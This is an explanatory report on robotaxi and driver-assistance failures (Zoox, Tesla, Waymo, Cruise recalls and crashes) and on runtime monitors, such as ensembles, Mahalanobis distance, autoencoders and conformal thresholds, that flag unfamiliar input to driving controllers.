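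Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind a Zoox car and moved across its lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. The wrong prediction helped cause the crash, because braking suddenly is a poor response to someone approaching from behind.

Zoox introduced temporary measures the day after each collision. It updated the software on its test cars in July and on its driverless cars in November. It then told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred and that neither had ever occurred on its driverless cars. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions in total to the braking, each involving a vulnerable road user. Zoox, like Cruise, argued that the risk was too low to count as a defect but filed a recall anyway. But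 a low average rate can hide a weakness in one situation, and Zoox's small fleet had two such collisions within a week.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covered far more cars and found no crashes. These were privately owned cars with driver-assistance features, so each had a person at the wheel. When the investigation opened, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints of what drivers called "phantom braking". *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, put the total at about 25,900 incidents. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many drivers reported that it happened in sunny weather, with shadows on the road.

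Some of the behaviour also coincided with Tesla's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. After such a change, a familiar product is in early deployment again. Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking in early 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But complaints had also risen around news coverage, so part of the change in numbers may reflect public attention.

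There were probably no crashes partly because the braking was mild. Losing 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half of Uber's limit for its test cars. Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in a driverless car. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

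### Slowing down for a flood

Waymo's flood recall followed an incident in which a car slowed down for a hazard but did not stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that a flood in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in late April, apparently the same incident. Waymo restricted its service on the day of the 20 April incident and decided four days later to recall all 3,791 affected systems.

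The car had detected the hazard, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, which might make a car skid, but it doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to carry the car away. The recall covers only "higher speed roadways". The filing gives no cause, but one possible explanation is that stopping is more dangerous on such roads.

Suppose a following driver on a wet road takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 4 m/s². To stop behind a stationary car, the driver needs 32 metres at 25 mph, 67 metres at 40 mph and about 150 metres at 65 mph. Heavy rain also makes the stopped car harder to see, and a collision at 40 mph involves about two and a half times as much energy as one at 25 mph.

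A controller that accounts for the danger of stopping on a fast road will need more evidence before it stops there. Suppose that, compared with stopping on a quiet street, stopping on a fast road is 10 times as bad and entering impassable water is 100 times as bad, while driving through passable water does no harm. The car should then stop on the quiet street if the probability that the water is impassable exceeds 1%, but on the fast road only if it exceeds 10%. A car applying this reasonable rule may still slow down and drive into an unfamiliar flood if it underestimates the danger. Turning off the road earlier would be better, but the car would need a warning before it reached the water.

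Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, but it did not change how the software responds when a car reaches a flood. A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the streets had flooded before any flash-flood advisory. One of the newspaper's videographers was in another Waymo car that got stuck three times, and a 20-minute journey took two and a half hours.

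Waymo then paused service more widely. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, and quotes the company calling such pauses "proactive decisions". NHTSA's recall notice (2026) describes the final remedy as under development, and Waymo does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026.

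Stopping for water can also cause trouble. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, water spouted from manhole covers and flooded two lanes of Oak Street. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). The car avoided the flood but made the traffic jam worse. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. The smaller fleet limited how many cars could get stuck, but the company still had to judge how long to keep the rest running.

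### Stopping at dark signals

Waymo's cars had caused a much larger obstruction in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left about a third of the city without power. The cars got through most of the 7,000 or more dark traffic signals they met that day, but they sent confirmation requests faster than remote staff could answer them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes videos of cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

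The city's streets were already congested because the signals were out, and police were directing traffic at some junctions. Waymo paused its service after officials asked residents to stay off the roads. It instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day.

In its reply to criticism, Waymo acknowledged that the delays had contributed to congestion, but attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage. It said it was refining the confirmation checks, which dated from its early deployment, and giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Its account gives the number of signals the cars crossed, but not how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the congestion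 Waymo caused.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith saw a more basic problem in where the cars stopped. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argued that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for how safe the stopped state must be. Smith also questioned whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, belongs at level 4 of the standard scale of driving automation. A level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without help from a person, whereas a level 3 system can depend on a person to take over. On this view, requesting help is acceptable only if the car can do something safe while it waits.

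Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move one car before they could free the next. This weakens a calculation that treats each car separately. A pause does little harm when one car waits at an otherwise working junction, but more when other cars are waiting behind it, some with their own requests still in the queue. If many of the requests came from cars that could have crossed safely, they were in effect false alarms, and each one did more harm as the others accumulated.

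Stopped cars do not usually injure anyone directly. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA reviewed incidents where cars had become immobilised and found no crashes or injuries among them. It said the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and how visible it was. But in an emergency, a blocked street can delay an ambulance or people trying to leave the area.

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, made this central to their criticism. Insurance Journal quotes Koopman calling on regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Cummings wanted federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for a major failure. Both argued that companies should have to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded that it was discussing emergency plans with the companies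 and drafting standards for remote drivers.

Making the cars more decisive should reduce requests, but a car that makes fewer requests must judge more situations correctly by itself. At a dark junction, for example, it may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for such signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

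## Moving on a wrong reading of the scene

A car can also cause harm by moving when it should stay still. In October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Waymo's cars have since driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and one had a collision after losing sight of the police officer directing it.

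### The Cruise crash

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the San Francisco crash from two reports Cruise commissioned, one on the company's conduct and one on the technical causes. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

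| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Speed of the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps onto the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software sends steering and braking commands |
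| 0 | 18.6 mph | The car hits her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | The car starts to pull over |
| +8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The car more than doubled its speed while a pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned model forecast that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. The forecast was correct, and she left the lane more than five seconds before the impact. But she was then stranded in traffic, and the car was still gaining speed as it came up beside her. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, whatever the driver expects the pedestrian to do.

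About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for the two hitting each other, so the prediction had no effect on the car's speed. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her and identified her only intermittently. It finally braked for something in the road ahead, which it treated as a possible person.

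The technical report concluded that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake when she entered its lane. The stopping-distance formula gives a similar result. At 18.4 mph, braking at 8 m/s² takes 4.2 metres, which leaves a little under 0.3 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. The software took 0.53 seconds just to send the braking command. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it would have needed only 2.3 metres to stop and had about 0.7 seconds to respond. Slowing down for a person stranded in the next lane would have made a fast reaction less important.

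Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But a person stuck between lanes of moving traffic is already a reason for caution, so the car didn't need to predict the whole sequence, rare as it was. According to the technical report, at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

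The late braking caused the collision, but a separate error caused the dragging. The car's collision-detection software classified the frontal impact as a side impact, relying on tracking information from just before the crash, when the car's own body largely blocked the lidar's view of the woman. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a real side impact, and the car began to do so in search of a minimal risk condition after being stationary for about a twentieth of a second. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

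The car dragged her about 20 feet. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, and one of its front wheels began to spin. The wheel slip put the software into a degraded mode that gradually brought the car to a halt. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A simple check on the car's own motion limited the harm, even though the software had not recognised that anyone was there.

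Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should not have moved again without their approval. Weighing the expected harm of each choice supports this. Suppose waiting a few seconds in the lane does 1 unit of harm and moving with a person under the car does 1,000. Moving is then justified only if the probability that someone is there is below about 0.1%. The software had correctly classified an object ahead as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, so it had no good basis for being that sure the space under the car was clear.

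The technical report found no hardware or software fault. The parts apparently worked as designed, but the design did not cover this situation, so better fault detection would not have prevented the crash.

Cruise also handled the evidence badly. The contractors working remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team didn't learn of it until early the next morning. Cruise then did not volunteer this information to regulators. It stopped its public service for a long time, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

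### Driving past school buses

When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off, drivers must wait until it has finished. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped beside such a bus on 22 September 2025, then steered around its front and drove along its whole left side while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on the basis of a single media report of the incident, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

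Waymo traced the behaviour to a change in its software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for the resulting recall of 3,067 systems, the cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as holding up the bus, and the car would move out of its way.

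The filing does not explain why the new predictions were wrong. A bus waiting for children stands still, just like a bus blocked by another car. The new method may have given too little weight to the lights, the stop arm and the children, which distinguish the two.

The case also shows that evidence gathered before a release can fail to apply after it. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. Those miles could not have revealed this failure, because the feature and the new prediction method had not yet run together. Testing either one alone might also have missed it.

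Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided to send a correction ahead of its normal release schedule, and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided on a formal recall. By then it knew of no collisions linked to the behaviour and 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November.

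Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, according to an email to the company from Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office.

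The lack of collisions is weak evidence that these passes were safe. Nineteen passes without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability of up to about 15% per pass. Waymo points out in its filing that the cars' sensors remained fully functional, but sensors help only if a child is visible in time. A car travelling at 15 mph that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs nearly 5 metres to stop, so it would hit a child who stepped out from in front of the bus 3 metres ahead of the car.

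### After the school-bus fix

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update, and in at least one case the immediate cause was different. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a query to remote assistance about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

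The car had stopped correctly and requested help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Changing how the software weighs the risk of impeding a bus would not prevent that. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, so the mistake wasn't unique to automated cars. But a wrong answer from remote assistance can be worse than no answer, because it can make a car that stopped under uncertainty start moving again.

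NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) dates the query to 6 November 2026, three days before the press reported it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. Waymo responded that its cars have received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

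Both statements are compatible with a fix that partly worked. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The rate of incidents per mile therefore fell by about 80% if just over half of them came after the update, but rose if nine in ten did. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth because the total number of incidents is hidden in the public version of NHTSA's document.

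Waymo's measure has a different weakness, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Waymo's internal monitoring found the earliest pass listed in its recall filing, and that pass led to no citation. Schools also run far fewer buses in the summer, which makes up much of the period since March.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had the same trouble making a correction last when its cars entered freeway construction zones. The company had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so its cars were still in early deployment on freeways. The table lists the entries into construction zones that Waymo reported in its two 2026 recall filings.

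| Date in 2026 | Reported entries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, then a recall and a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | A software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3, near Burlingame, California | California's restriction, a nationwide halt and a new recall |

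The April and May entries happened in different ways. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 systems, attributes the problem to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars who thought it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. That would fit a car avoiding other traffic, but it doesn't establish the cause.

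The "and/or" in Waymo's explanation covers two different faults that can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a lorry is merging close by, and staying in the lane carries an expected penalty of 2, while moving into the next lane carries no penalty if that lane is open and a penalty of 50 if it is closed. The car should then move over only if the probability of a closure is below 4%.

- **Failure to recognise the zone:** The cones make a closure 60% likely, but the software puts the probability at 1%. The expected cost of moving over then appears to be 0.5, so the car enters the closed lane.
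- **Wrong priority:** The software correctly estimates 60%, but its designers or its training have set the cost of entering a closed lane at 3 instead of 50. The expected cost appears to be 1.8, and the car again enters.

When both numbers are right, the expected cost of moving over is 30, and the car stays where it is. Better recognition would correct the first fault but not the second, because in that case the software has already identified the lane as probably closed.

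Waymo's June update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. The company also changed how it identifies planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that enter one. It started installing the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

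By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing for the new recall, 26E086, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later, three cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

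The filings describe 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. We can't tell from these figures whether the June update helped, because Waymo restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring and the filings don't give freeway mileage for either period.

The entries also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 happening on just three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas a closure that confuses one human driver may not confuse the next. One misread closure can therefore send several cars towards the same road crew before the company reacts.

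### California's restriction and the new recalls

The day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, a Waymo car came up behind a traffic break, in which the California Highway Patrol slows traffic to clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back. According to Rivers, the Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A controller without a good model of a traffic break could plausibly treat the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle to get past.

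California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that the cars' repeated entries into construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because people and equipment were present. The department noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. About a week after the ban began, Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States.

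Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, so press reports give different dates. Rivers, drawing on the recall documents, counts 4,488 vehicles, covering the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, a figure that matches the June recall and probably comes from it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. As of late November it had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem, so it was keeping its cars off freeways.

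The other recall concerns police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

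### When something disappears from view

Losing sight of an officer is only weak evidence that the officer's instruction no longer applies. Suppose a car is 99% sure that an officer is still holding it back, and a lorry then passes between them. If the officer is still there, the chance of being hidden at that moment might be 10%. If the officer has left, the car will certainly not see anyone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the officer is still there becomes

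0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 91%

A controller that reacts only to what it can see at each moment would in effect lower this probability from 99% to zero.

Poor use of recent history also contributed to other crashes. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Cruise's software lost track of a woman whom another car had just hit a few feet away, which Koopman compares to forgetting that she was there. Both cars had received enough information to predict that a person would be nearby.

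The school-bus failure had a different source, because the software could misjudge what the bus was about to do even with the bus in plain view. But there too, the car had already stopped or slowed for the right reason, and the software later overrode it. Designers could require stronger evidence for leaving a stop than for making one. This would probably have helped at the school buses and after the Cruise collision, where waiting a little longer would have done little harm.

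The same rule can do harm elsewhere. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked other traffic while they waited for confirmation at junctions that many of them could probably have crossed safely. On a freeway, the cars approached the cones at speed, so they could not wait in place for better evidence.

### What recall filings reveal about causes

Waymo's filings for the school-bus recall and the June freeway recall both leave the description of the cause blank. The school-bus filing does explain the mechanism in its description of the defect. The freeway filing lists only the two possible faults and doesn't show how many of the 13 entries each one explains.

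Neither filing identifies the component that failed or explains how developers built it. Waymo uses learned networks to predict what other road users will do, so the change behind the school-bus failure probably involved such a network. The tendency to avoid impeding a bus could come from a hand-written rule, training or both. These recalls therefore don't directly measure how neural networks behave in unfamiliar situations.

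Waymo also wrote both accounts, which may be accurate but incomplete. In the school-bus filing, the company describes an increased rate of passes, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed buses before the August release, for reasons it does not discuss. If so, even a perfect fix for the new fault would not have prevented every incident.

The Cruise reconstruction could be much more detailed because it drew on 195 pages of investigation reports, which included speeds and classifications at fractions of a second. Even those reports had redactions and left out recommendations on safety engineering. The cause of the January incident in Austin is fairly clear only because the bus carried cameras and the NTSB published the question the car sent and the answer it received.

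## Recognising unfamiliar input while operating

A runtime monitor checks whether the controller can be trusted on its current input. This differs from checking for broken parts, which would not have prevented the Cruise crash. Most monitors compute a single score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### What the monitors measure

One common score is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks like the ten in the highway study of 2020. Suppose five networks forecast how fast the van on the left will be moving when it reaches the stop line. At an ordinary junction they might give 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 m/s, and at the junction with dark signals 0, 6, 1, 8 and 3 m/s. The standard deviation is 0.4 m/s in the first case and 3.0 m/s in the second, so a threshold of 1 m/s separates them. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. They also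 learn from the same recordings, so all five may agree on a wrong forecast if those recordings contain only vans that stop.

A cheaper method measures how far an input lies from the training data inside a single network. Before its last layer, the network has turned the image *x* into a list of numbers called features, *f*(*x*). Engineers run the training images through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class *c*. They also record the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

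*d*²(*x*) = min_c (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to features that normally vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 3 in the first adds 9 to the score, while a deviation of 10 in the second adds only 1.

Sikar and Garcez (2024) explain in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* that the method assumes the features of each class follow a multivariate bell curve. The method also depends on what the network has learned to represent. Hodge and colleagues note that a new kind of object may share the texture or shape of a familiar one, so the features may barely change. The method can also raise a false alarm when a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings encounters a black one, although the colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions.

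Engineers can set a distance threshold by finding where the controller starts to fail. Sikar and Garcez brightened the camera images of a simulated car in steps, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The network's steering was barely acceptable after a shift of 80 and useless after a shift of 120. They propose that the system stop or hand over control beyond such a limit. But a limit found this way applies only to the kinds of change the engineers thought to test.

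Measuring reconstruction error requires a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then redraws the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on the controller's own data should redraw familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the average squared difference between the original and the copy. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) applies a version of this method to a simulated emergency-braking system in which rain makes the perception network misjudge distances. The monitor raised the alarm within a second, with very few false alarms, and took about as long to run as the perception network.

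An autoencoder often reconstructs fine detail badly, including detail that doesn't matter for braking. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore gave more weight to the parts of the image that most influenced the controller's output. This should reduce needless alarms, but it could also prevent an alarm about an object that the controller wrongly ignores.

Vision-language models bring in knowledge from outside the driving data. One such model, CLIP, converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers, so the score can be how closely a camera image matches a phrase such as "clear, open road". Engineers can also ask a larger model whether the scene is abnormal and use the probability it gives to "yes". A review by Hodge and colleagues describes an experiment in which CLIP detected images from unfamiliar but similar-looking classes with over 90% accuracy, given only the names of those classes. Nobody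 has a complete list of such names for everything a vehicle might encounter on the road. The review also warns that slight noise can make the accuracy of such models collapse. Their training data are so broad that they may already include the supposedly new test images, which would inflate the results.

Querying a large model at every step also takes a lot of computation. According to *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), monitors that judge camera images this way can generally recognise a failure only after its consequences are visible.

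### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from familiar cases alone. Engineers take *n* cases that they kept out of training, calculate the score of each and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they can accept a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 held-out drives and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 2.9, 3.4 and 4.1, the threshold is 3.4, and any drive with a higher score raises an alarm.

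The method works because a new drive from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, because (*n* + 1) × 0.99 must be no larger than *n*. With 99 cases, the threshold is the highest score, and a new familiar case has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it. With 98 cases, using the highest score as the threshold would allow a rate of 1 in 99, which is slightly above 1%. A rate of 0.1% requires 999 cases.

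The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of cases the engineers might have drawn, so with 99 cases there is still a 14% chance that the threshold gives a false-alarm rate above 2%.

The calculation does not guarantee that the monitor will catch a novel hazard, because it uses no examples of hazards. A monitor that assigned random scores would also meet the 1% guarantee, but it would catch only 1% of hazards.

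Video makes it harder to collect enough cases. The ranking argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, but each video frame closely resembles the next. At ten frames a second, 99 successive frames cover less than ten seconds on one street. Engineers can instead count a whole drive as one case and use its highest score, but then they need 99 separate drives. Counting by drive also makes the false-alarm rate more useful, because a 1% rate then applies to drives, whereas false alarms on 1% of frames would average one every ten seconds.

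The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On familiar tasks, a standard conformal threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limit in 57% to 71% of 14 experiments, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average. On unfamiliar tasks, it did so in at most 21%.

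Podolinsky and colleagues' own monitor, VLA-TuG, uses a stricter procedure that also needs examples of failed runs. It searches for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm limit and a minimum rate of early detection, with 90% confidence. It found none in four to seven of the 14 experiments, depending on the target, and so set no threshold. The thresholds it found met both targets every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, they met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of cases and the detection minimum in 57% to 90%.

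Some monitors vary the threshold over time, because scores drift even when nothing is wrong. Ma and colleagues do this for robot arms. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on the same approach and studies whether deliberately altered examples make a monitor more robust in new conditions. A time-based threshold suits a robot repeating a task better than a car, because the timing of events differs from one car trip to the next.

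### Robust imitative planning and CARNOVEL

An influential experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used an ensemble both to flag unfamiliar input and to choose a car's path. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. Their method, robust imitative planning, scores each path by its lowest estimate and picks the path with the highest score.

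Suppose three networks rate two paths at a roundabout out of 10. Driving straight over the central island gets 10, 9 and 1, because two of the networks have learned only that roads continue ahead. Following the curve gets 6, 5 and 6. The island has the higher average, 6.7 against 5.7, but a car that compares the lowest ratings follows the curve, which has a minimum of 5 against the island's 1. This method protects the car only if at least one network gives the dangerous path a low rating.

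Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks designed to differ from the training data. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Scene type | Single network | Ensemble average | Most pessimistic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
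| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Busy town | 47% | 65% | 63% |

The averaging method did about as well as the pessimistic one. It averages the logarithms of probabilities, so one network that assigns a path an extremely low probability can pull the average far down. Each scene type had only 40 to 110 trials, so small differences between the two ensemble methods may be due to chance.

To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes for each method that had ended in a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement among the networks about the chosen path was a useful warning sign, but a single network's estimate of its own uncertainty was not. Four seconds is long enough to stop from city speeds. However, the car still failed on more than half of the roundabout trials, so detecting an unfamiliar scene often didn't help it find a good path.

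An adaptive version, AdaRIP, requests a path from an expert when disagreement between the networks passes a threshold, then updates the networks with that path. In the experiments, the expert was CARLA's built-in autopilot. Success on the hardest tasks rose as the expert supplied more paths, though Filos and colleagues warn that the method learns slowly and may lose what it learned earlier. On a real road, the expert would have to respond within seconds.

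### How much warning recent monitors give

Newer monitors learn from examples of failure instead of measuring unfamiliarity. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one for three driving models in the CARLA simulator. It uses each model's internal features for other road users, the car's own plan and the road layout to estimate whether the car will collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds. It increases the driving model's running time by 0.2% to 2.7%.

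The table compares it with a simpler score, which measures how much the car's recent plans and commands have changed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen moment shortly before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average warning time counts each missed failure as zero seconds.

| Driving model | Monitor | AUROC | Failures flagged | Average warning |
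|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Changes in plan | 0.715 | 51% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | Internal features | 0.833 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Changes in plan | 0.751 | 57% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | Internal features | 0.868 | 73% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Changes in plan | 0.810 | 72% | 1.16 s |
| VAD | Internal features | 0.853 | 71% | 1.23 s |

These results allow false alarms in up to 5% of ordinary frames, or about three minutes in every hour. When the new monitor flagged a failure, it did so 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average. A car at 40 mph covers 25 to 31 metres in that time and needs about 27 metres to stop, so it would have to brake hard at almost every alarm, including the false ones. The test did not count alarms more than two seconds ahead. When Liang and colleagues extended the limit to three seconds, the average warning, with misses counted as zero, rose to between 1.0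 and 1.7 seconds. Warning times were shorter on routes with collisions involving vehicles or pedestrians than on routes with traffic violations or collisions with fixed objects.

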